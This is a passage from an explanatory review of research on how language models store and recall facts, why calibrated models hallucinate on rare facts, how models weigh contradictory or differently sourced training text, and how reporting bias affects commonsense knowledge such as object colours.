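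The forecast about size has not held up. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model saw the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and had to complete the sentence stating the fact or answer a question about it. The researchers counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model's parameters, if the model usually succeeded at either task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share encoded rose from 15% at one billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion, which is less than a sixth of BLOOM-176B's size.

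Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, so we can't tell exactly how wrong the forecast was. But no developer is known to have built a model with close to a quadrillion parameters. The straight line described one family of models trained on one body of text, and it could not account for better data or training methods.

Storing a fact turned out to be different from being able to produce it. Calderon and colleagues also asked four questions about each fact without the surrounding passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four right. Without thinking, meaning without writing out intermediate text before answering, the strongest models failed this test on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro separate the two abilities:

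| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Part of the contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks with a helpful passage, but it counts as "known" only if the model answers all four questions correctly without the passage. Requiring four right answers also magnifies small differences. If the four questions were independent, success rates of 96% and 89% on a single question would become 85% and 63% on all four, almost exactly the figures in the table. The true gap in recall between popular and obscure facts may therefore be closer to 7 points than to 21.

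Two other results still support the distinction. When models only had to choose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had encoded the link in both directions. In models built for thinking, using it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. These were simple facts that needed no chain of deductions. If thinking only improved guessing, there would be less reason to expect it to help so much more with encoded facts.

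### Recovering facts with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make stored facts easier to produce. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first, rewarding only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact covered in the training questions, so the models could not have memorised the answers during this stage. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. Across three benchmarks, the average gain was about 27% of the original score.

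To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training, then looked at the questions where the model's top answer had been wrong. If the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, it became the top answer after training about 52% of the time. If it never appeared, it still became the top answer 6% to 13% of the time.

A score of zero out of 128 does not prove that a fact is missing. A model that gives the right answer 1% of the time will miss it in all 128 draws with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Some of the recovered answers may have been better guesses rather than stored facts, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. But with 256 attempts per question, the original models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from raising the probability of answers the models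 could already produce occasionally.

The method made little difference on SimpleQA, a quiz of deliberately difficult questions. The three models got between 4% and 5% of it right both before and after the training. When correct answers almost never appear, the reward has almost nothing to reinforce.

These findings show that when the strongest current models get a rarely mentioned Wikipedia fact wrong, they have more often stored it than failed to learn it. They either produce it only when the question resembles the original text or rank it below a wrong answer. Kandpal and colleagues had concluded from low accuracy on rarely mentioned facts that models struggled to learn them. Mention counts still affect how reliably a model can produce a fact, but they are a poor test of whether the model stored it at all. The 95% storage rate for Wikipedia facts does not carry over to facts from a single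 local newspaper, because Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent and developers take care to include them in training data. If no training document states a fact, neither more thinking nor training with rewards can recover it.

### What a model answers when it has never seen the fact

The facts that appear only once in a corpus give a good estimate of how often facts missing from it will come up, even though nobody can count the missing facts. Alan Turing had the idea, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

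Given a corpus of N statements of people's birthdays, the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new is about equal to the share of the N statements that are the only one about their subject. We can see this by removing one statement at random and treating it as the next one. Its subject will be missing from the remaining N − 1 statements exactly when it was the only statement about that person.

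The same result follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the fraction of all birthday statements, inside and outside the corpus, that concern person i. After N − 1 random statements, the probability that the next one concerns a person not yet seen is, on average,

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

Among N random statements, the expected number of people who appear exactly once is Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives the first expression again. This holds whether fame is spread evenly or concentrated on a few celebrities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, cites proofs that for a single corpus the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

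Kalai and Vempala applied this to facts that follow no rule, which they call arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* was published in 1977, which nobody could work out from general principles. If an arbitrary fact appears nowhere in the corpus, a model can only guess or decline to answer. With systematic facts, a model that has learned the rule can get new cases right.

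Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They illustrate it with birthdays. Suppose a made-up corpus contains 100 million birthday statements. Of these, 20 million are the only statement about their subject, so the singleton rate is 20%. The other 80 million are about 4 million better-known people, with 20 statements each. If birthday questions involve people in the same proportions as the statements do, about 20% of the questions will be about someone who isn't in the corpus. A model that guesses their birthdays will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so it will get about 19.9% of all the questions wrong.

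In this corpus, 20 million of the 24 million people (83%) appear only once, but statements about them make up 20% of all statements, and the theorem uses that 20%. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once, leaves unclear whether the 20% is a share of people or of statements.

The errors this argument predicts concern people the model has never seen. The model could still remember all 20 million of the birthdays it has seen once. Those singletons only indicate how common unseen people are. Real models often fail on facts with ten relevant documents, as BLOOM did, so their error rates should be well above this minimum.

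The theorem gives the minimum precisely. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, E is 364 and the second and third terms come to 0.5% and 1.5%, which leaves a floor of 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 statements the third term alone would be 90%, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

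For birthdays, δ covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those answers and their total share in the true distribution of text. If the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small. This is why a base model can't easily escape the floor by declining to answer. If texts almost always follow a question about a birthday with a date, a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" fits the texts badly and has a large δ.

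The result depends on several assumptions. Each person's birthday must be random and unrelated to everyone else's, so that it can't be inferred from anything else in the corpus. Birthplaces would fit less well, because a person's country can often be guessed from their surname. The training text must contain no errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to make the model less accurate. Each fact must also have one correct answer and one way of writing it, which excludes obscure facts that two sources report differently. The questions must follow the same distribution as the text. A user who asks only about celebrities will see fewer mistakes than the floor implies, while one who asks about neighbours will see more.

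The theorem applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can change how a model behaves when it is unsure, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

### Testing the floor

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier version of the theorem, in which the singleton rate is called the monofact rate. They drew training sets of 5,000 records from 20,000 true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record was repeated. They used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. Such a model can join pieces of different true records into a false one, for instance by giving *Dune: Part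 Two* the wrong director.

When a few records were much more common than the rest, the results followed the theory. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 80%, the share of the model's generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 45%. Under the theorem, the error rate must be at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, so models with a 45% error rate at an 80% monofact rate must have been far from calibrated.

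Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training records twice. This cut the rate of false records by up to half while the monofact rate stayed the same. They suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicate documents before training, might do better to put some back. Every duplicated record in their experiment was true, which a developer working with web text could not assume.

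They also gave Google's Gemini long lists of invented statements in its prompt and had it produce more. Again, false statements became more common as the monofact rate rose. But when repetition was spread more evenly across the statements, the relationship was weak in the bigram models and absent in Gemini. In those tests, the monofact rate varied only between 70% and 90%, a narrow range in which to look for a trend. These experiments support the general direction of the theory, but neither involved pretraining a large language model, so they don't show how close such a model comes to the floor.

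### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday scores higher on average, by 1/365 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

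p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 50%, for an expected 0.4 points. At 75% it should decline, since answering would cost it 0.2 points on average.

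Some school examinations already penalise wrong answers, and earlier tests of hallucination in language models have done so too. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests on which developers compete to do the same, because a separate hallucination test will have little influence if the others all reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated openly. If it were left unstated, no single model could be best under every penalty, and developers would argue over which penalty was fair.

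The proposal changes when answering is worthwhile, and it works only as well as a model can estimate its own chance of being right. If a birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, a base model will usually spread its probability over many dates, which is a usable sign that it doesn't know the answer. But the model may put 90% of its probability on a mistake that thousands of texts repeat, and that answer would pass even a strict threshold.

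## When training texts contradict one another, does a model do more than follow the majority?

As the seven-to-three example showed, the training loss favours a model that reproduces the proportions of answers in its training texts. To test whether models do more than this, researchers have trained them on texts that contradict one another in known proportions. They found that models can depart from those proportions by giving extra probability to answers that follow a general rule, and by learning to give some kinds of text more weight than others.

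### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the training text, each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random, so a line that should read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions apply one false rule to every problem of a type, for example by always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

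After training small models from scratch on this text, Krestnikov compared the probability they gave to the correct solution with the total for every wrong solution that the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, because half of the training solutions to each problem were correct. It might assign the other 50% to the wrong solution that appeared in training or spread it over all the possible errors, but wrong solutions get 50% in total either way.

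Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates a model's preference for the truth. Suppose each problem has five possible wrong solutions, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The correct solution is then five times as likely as any single wrong one on every problem, even though the wrong solutions together are just as likely as the correct one. In Krestnikov's text, each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

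At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat the wrong one from the training text in 87% of comparisons, but its share was only 59%, as reported earlier. A second set of problems, each with only a right or only a wrong solution in the training text, gave 59.4%. An even split would have minimised the loss, so the extra nine points are a by-product of how the model learns. One plausible cause is that correct solutions all follow the same few procedures, while the model has to memorise each random error separately.

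Models with 3.5 million to 26 million parameters had shares of 19% to 44%, but this does not mean that they favoured errors, because very small models also put probability on solutions that never appeared in training. Even after training on similar problems with no errors, the smallest model had a share of only 64%.

The one-on-one comparison still measures something a user would notice. Under greedy decoding, a model can produce the correct solution when that solution has only half of the probability, if many different errors share the other half. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions to 500 test problems, those trained with random errors solved 53%, and those trained with the consistent false rules solved 36%.

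### Errors that follow a pattern

The correct solutions had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any of the four sizes. Their share was between 44% and 49%. Much of the shortfall below 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probability.

Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. In one test, a program made false copies of Wikipedia paragraphs by always replacing a given name with the same substitute, such as France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of true and false text gave the higher probability to the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

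Larger models, trained on 500,000 worked solutions, showed what happens between these extremes. In some of the training texts, the program made a wrong answer by adding a number from a fixed table of ten to the right one. A digit in the problem, or the sum of two or three digits, determined which number it added. The more digits were involved, the harder it was for a model to predict the error. These are the results at 474 million parameters:

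| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule for all problems of a type | 49.9% |
| From the table, using one digit | 43.4% |
| From the table, using the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| From the table, using the sum of three digits | 48.8% |

Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar figures for the first three rows. When a model could predict which error would appear, the correct answer's share fell below the 50% that copying would give. However, the model still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer the program had chosen, by about 65 to 35. The share was low because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic rather than favouring the false system.

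In general, a false rule that applies everywhere is as easy to learn as a true one. One such rule did worse than the true one, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. It changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

### When the errors are in the majority

Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When solutions using a consistent false rule made up 60% of the text, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80% of the text, the figure was 90%. These figures are shares of pairs, not probabilities the models assigned. In the first case, a model that copied frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a 60% probability on every problem and so favour it in every pair. The models in this test had only 3.5 million parameters, and their estimates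 varied from problem to problem.

Random errors did less damage, even when they outnumbered the correct solutions. With two random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a share of 45%, whereas copying would give 33%. With four errors for each correct solution, the share was 36% instead of 20%. This matches the theory for human sources, in which a minority can supply the most common answer if everyone else makes different mistakes. But the model also gave the correct solution more probability than its frequency in the training data.

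A false rule that is consistent within one type of problem may still clash with the rest of mathematics. In a further test, Krestnikov added steps that checked the answer to one type of problem against another type. Correct solutions then won 61% to 71% of comparisons with the false rule, up from about 50%. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this test, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects a real shift in probability.

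### An explanation that failed

In the first version of the work, Krestnikov argued that models favour truth because training rewards compression. A text takes fewer bits to encode when a few rules can predict it, so the more complicated a false system is, the more probability a model should assign to the true one instead.

The main evidence came from adding false rules. Correct solutions won 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two, assigned to problems at random. But when Krestnikov later calculated the share of probability on the correct answer, it was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had split the probability of the errors between two answers without moving any of it to the correct one. Another test used false rules that stored between one and 64 separate numbers, and it also gave no sign that complicated rules lose more.

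Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models penalise false systems in proportion to their complexity. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models favour truth at every size and that they give consistent errors more probability than correct solutions because the false rules are simpler. The remaining finding is that correct solutions have a modest advantage over errors that the model can't predict. This finding comes from models of at most three billion parameters trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

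### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

The worked solutions all looked alike, so nothing about them suggested that one writer was more careful than another. Ordinary text contains many clues about how careful its writer was. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use them.

The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, covering date and place of birth, university, subject of study and employer. For each person, five biographies in newspaper style used one set, and five in the style of a novel used the other. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on all the biographies. They then put each detail into a short, plain sentence and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

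The newspaper version beat the novel version in 63.9% of the tests, although counting would give neither an advantage. The figure ranged from 55% for employers to 80% for dates of birth. Newspaper style also beat social-media style, in 60.7% of tests, but did no better or worse than scientific-report style. Correctly spelled biographies beat misspelled ones in 59.5% of tests. Newspapers kept their advantage over novels even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question.

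Some of this advantage may come from the texts' clarity rather than their apparent reliability. The novel-style biographies open with phrases such as "Once upon a time" and surround the facts with decorative language. Even when no texts conflicted, the model learned facts faster and more accurately from newspaper and scientific styles.

In the next experiment, the sources differed only in name. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some of the people, the training text also included biographies with no named source, which supported group A's version nine times as often as group B's. For the others, it contained only one biography from each group. The fine-tuned model tended to favour group A's version for these people too. When the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

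Counting the texts about these people could not have produced this result, because each version of their details appeared once. The model had learned from other people's biographies that group A's newspapers usually agreed with the rest of the text, and this affected what it learned about new people. It could learn this even when the groups differed only in whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

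Li and colleagues could remove or reverse the preference for newspapers in the same way. It disappeared when the extra biographies supported newspapers and novels equally often. When nine in ten supported the novels, the model came to favour novels. The researchers suggest that the original preference also forms this way during pretraining, because newspapers agree with other texts more often than novels do. They could not test this, because that would require pretraining large models on altered text.

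### Learning to rely on a meaningless tag

A newspaper's name might still carry associations from pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by using two random strings of letters as sources.

Researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. One kind was definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", which stated whom an alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two strings, used as a tag. The other kind was questions and answers that used the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did, so an alias defined as Socrates would come with answers about someone else.

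In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but without any questions or answers. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked only for the name behind an alias. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

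The researchers can partly explain this. After the first stage, adjustments that help the model predict a definition with the reliable tag also tend to help it answer questions about that alias. This is less true for the unreliable tag. They measured this difference before the model had seen any of the new definitions, but they are not sure what causes it. It is also unclear why the model, when asked for names, did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before.

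The researchers also tried imperfect tags, pairing the first with true definitions 95% of the time and the second with false ones 95% of the time. The model relied on the tag more than on the evidence about each alias. It absorbed the first tag's occasional false definitions more than the second tag's occasional true ones, so a source's good record can help its mistakes spread.

The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes a similar finding to Berglund and colleagues (2023). The paper also suggests that the model in effect infers how reliable a source is, because that best explains how the source's statements fit the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only artificial data, but they warn that in real text, conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might gain credibility in the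 same way if enough other documents appear to support them.

### Truthful and untruthful writers

A model that could learn only about named sources would have no basis for judging an unfamiliar website. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that models group writers into types, called personas. If truthful writers share a style or certain beliefs, a model can recognise the type and predict what such a writer would say on a new subject.

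To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On the remaining 164 questions, which concerned unrelated facts, an automatic judge rated 39% of the model's answers truthful before the training and 74% afterwards. Human judges were stricter, but their ratings also rose, from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

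The model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 31%. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for a habit of false answers carrying over to new questions than for a habit of true answers doing so.

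In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, and several simulated writers used the two meanings in different proportions. In one version, some writers were truthful about nearly every operation and others about almost none. The model could then predict how a truthful writer would use an operation it had never seen that writer use.

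In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of operations. The training data still included the true meaning of every operation, but the model no longer extended a writer's truthfulness to new cases. For the most truthful writer, it predicted false answers on the new operation because the most similar writer in the training data had used that operation falsely. So models can extend truthfulness to new subjects only if writers who are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

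In the first version, the researchers could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal numbers, whichever writer it was imitating. This suggests that the model computes both answers and then selects one. Fine-tuning would then only need to change that selection, which may be why a few examples can have a large effect.

### What an internal signal of truth measures

Other researchers have found that a simple formula, applied to a model's internal numbers, can often separate true statements from false ones on many subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how this signal can arise from frequency in the training data, so it may not be evidence that models can identify what is true regardless of what most texts say.

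One idea is that false statements tend to occur together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

Their simplest training examples contain two facts each, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading lowers its average loss on the second answer by

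−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The entropy of whether an example is correct is 0.69 nats when half of the examples are correct and 0.056 nats when 99% are. Even at 99%, small models learned to tell correct examples from incorrect ones. They memorised the usual answers within about 1,000 training steps, and the signal separating true from false appeared after about 7,500.

In this artificial world, the true answer to a question is defined as the one that the training examples usually give. If most examples gave a false answer, the same process would mark it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise describe the signal in real models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

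They also tested Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on statements about which languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true statements as after two false ones. Pushing its internal numbers in the "true" direction made the correct answer more probable again, so the signal affects what the model writes.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened, certainly did not happen or was uncertain. Pairs of events from the same article were both marked as non-events about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels reflect what the article reports, so if a newspaper correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike counts as false. The figures therefore show that articles differ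 in how many non-events they mention, not that errors cluster.

### Larger and more recent models

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times the size of the model that learned from newspapers and novels. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to name respected people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all.

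These changes did not affect how far the model adopted the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. How consistent the documents were with one another and how directly they restated the claim mattered more.

This result is consistent with the earlier ones because all of the invented documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a respected source and a doubtful one within the new text. The experiment shows that a model can adopt a claim repeated thousands of times even when the claim has no credible source. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether credibility would settle a conflict between two new claims.

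Models also respond to sources named in a prompt, without further training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when documents in a prompt conflict, models clearly favour those from more reputable sources, even when they can decline to answer. The paper also introduces a form of fine-tuning that stops repeated claims from swaying models while preserving their preferences among sources.

A model that favours reputable sources may still use information about reliability incorrectly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt gave a predictor's choice and stated how often the predictor was right. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its choice should multiply the odds on that option by 3r/(1 − r).

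At 25% this factor is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. At 0% the model should rule out the predicted option. Instead, both models moved towards the predictor's choice in both cases, and moved further when its stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with distinguishing between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but not using that judgement. The predictor test is a clear case of the second failure, because the prompt stated the reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point out that an overall rating of a source has limited value, because the source's credibility depends on the claim.

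### Agreement as a measure of reliability

Testing whether models trust the right sources requires an independent measure of which sources deserve trust. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) takes models that process both images and text and compares the credibility they assign to eight news outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers treat a match as agreement with one disputed professional standard, not as proof that the models are right about an outlet.

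Training has a similar limitation, since in the experiments with newspapers and tags, a source gained influence by agreeing with other text. The model therefore does more than count how often a single claim appears, and it can go against the majority. Suppose seven forum posts give one date for a battle and three encyclopedia articles give another. If the model has learned that encyclopedias agree with other texts far more often than forum posts do, it may favour the date in the three articles.

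As with the copied employment records, though, a source can agree with other texts simply by repeating whatever most of them say.

Suppose the most common answer is right on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. A source that always repeats the most common answer agrees with the majority on all 100, while a source that is always right agrees on only 90. Scoring sources by how often they agree with the majority would rank the first source higher, even though it is wrong on all ten questions where the two differ.

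## Why can models get wrong what everyone knows?

Learning which sources to trust helps only if some source states the right answer. People don't write down what everyone knows, such as that a neighbour came home breathing or that a new colleague has a spleen. A program that counts what sentences mention will therefore misjudge what people are like, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Why writers leave out the obvious

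In their 2013 paper on reporting bias, Gordon and Van Durme also examined the output of Knext, a program that turned sentences from books, news, blogs and Wikipedia into general claims about the world. Knext extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. Repetition was also a weak guide to quality. In an evaluation of 480 claims, judges preferred those that Knext had found at least twice to those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference.

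Accidents show the same distortion. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times. Per mile travelled, a crash was about 650 times as likely on a motorcycle as on a plane. Yet web pages of the time mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme start their explanation with the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative and that speakers follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who mentions "the man with two legs" breaks this maxim, and listeners will look for a reason. Stating the obvious can therefore mislead them into thinking, for example, that another man nearby has only one leg.

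Writers also want to be interesting. Reports of a forest fire list the houses destroyed, even when readers expect such losses, but rarely the chipmunks killed. Writers leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, like a scratch on somebody's arm. Because writers consider importance as well as surprise, we can't correct the bias by assuming that whatever they seldom mention is common.

A short formula shows what is missing. Suppose that a fraction wᵢ of all bananas have colour i, and that a writer who comes across one mentions its colour with probability rᵢ. Colour i then makes up this share of the mentions:

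wᵢrᵢ / (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …).

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. If writers came across nine yellow bananas for every green one, they must have been about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it was green. But the same counts would arise if most bananas were green and writers mentioned every colour equally often, so we can't tell from the counts alone which colour is more common.

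### Facts that few people know and facts that everyone knows

A training corpus may rarely state either a minor official's birthplace or the fact that people sleep every night. The birthplace is a long-tail fact that nothing else in the corpus implies, whereas many sentences imply the fact about sleep without stating it. "I hadn't slept in days" makes sense only if people normally sleep daily. Gordon and Van Durme give similar examples for other facts, such as "Both my legs hurt" and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". Counts of explicit statements miss these sentences, but a model trained to predict them could still learn the facts they imply. A larger corpus will contain more sentences that imply obvious facts, but it may never mention the official's birthplace again.

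Models can get obvious facts wrong because writers tend to mention the exceptions. When writers mention a banana's colour, for example, it is usually not yellow. A model can learn the wrong colour from these explicit phrases or the right one from indirect evidence, and researchers have used colour to test which happens.

### What colour is a banana?

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, from blinking to dying. They compared these frequencies with scores from three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models did better than phrase counts on some common actions, including eating, but worse on breathing and thinking. They overestimated dying even more than the phrase counts did, and BERT's most likely word after "The person is" was "killed". Overall,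 the models' scores were further from the estimated frequencies, with Kullback–Leibler divergences of 3.08 to 3.77, against 2.94 for the phrase counts.

This test has a weakness, which Shwartz and Choi acknowledge in part. A model's score for a word is not an estimate of how often the event occurs. If texts often continue "The person is" with "killed", a model that gives the word a high probability is doing what it was trained to do.

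They also tested colour, by hiding the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and having BERT and RoBERTa predict them. Further training on a million such sentences raised the larger BERT model's accuracy from 56% to 70%. But the correct answers were whatever colours Wikipedia used, including oddities such as a "blue cat", so a model could score well by reproducing the bias.

Paik and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects appears in each of 11 colours. For 198 of the objects, including carrots and spinach, one colour dominated. If writers follow Grice's maxim, they should seldom mention the colour of such objects, and data from Google Books supported this. A colour word came before 5.6% of the mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts and cars, which can be almost any colour.

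Choosing the colour that most often preceded the name of a single-colour object gave the right answer 44% of the time. The best versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT were right between 34% and 43% of the time. Their rankings of the colours also correlated more strongly with the phrase counts (0.63 on average) than with people's judgments (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

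In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size and found no benefit from larger models. They also showed that how often a colour is mentioned depends heavily on the circumstances of writing. For single-colour objects, the most frequent colour in Wikipedia matched people's choice in 36% of cases, compared with 80% for the most frequent colour in labels that people had attached to objects in photographs. Wikipedia's top colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

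All of these language models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger ones, which had also learned only from text. Each model saw five examples and then completed a sentence beginning "It is known that most", followed by the name of the object. These are the results for single-colour objects, with estimated sizes for GPT-3:

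| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | none | 44% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% |

Even 81% may understate what PaLM had learned. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors and considered only one a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from the way the dataset was made. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as model size increased, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. If the larger models had merely learned the phrases more thoroughly, their correlation with the phrase counts should have risen.

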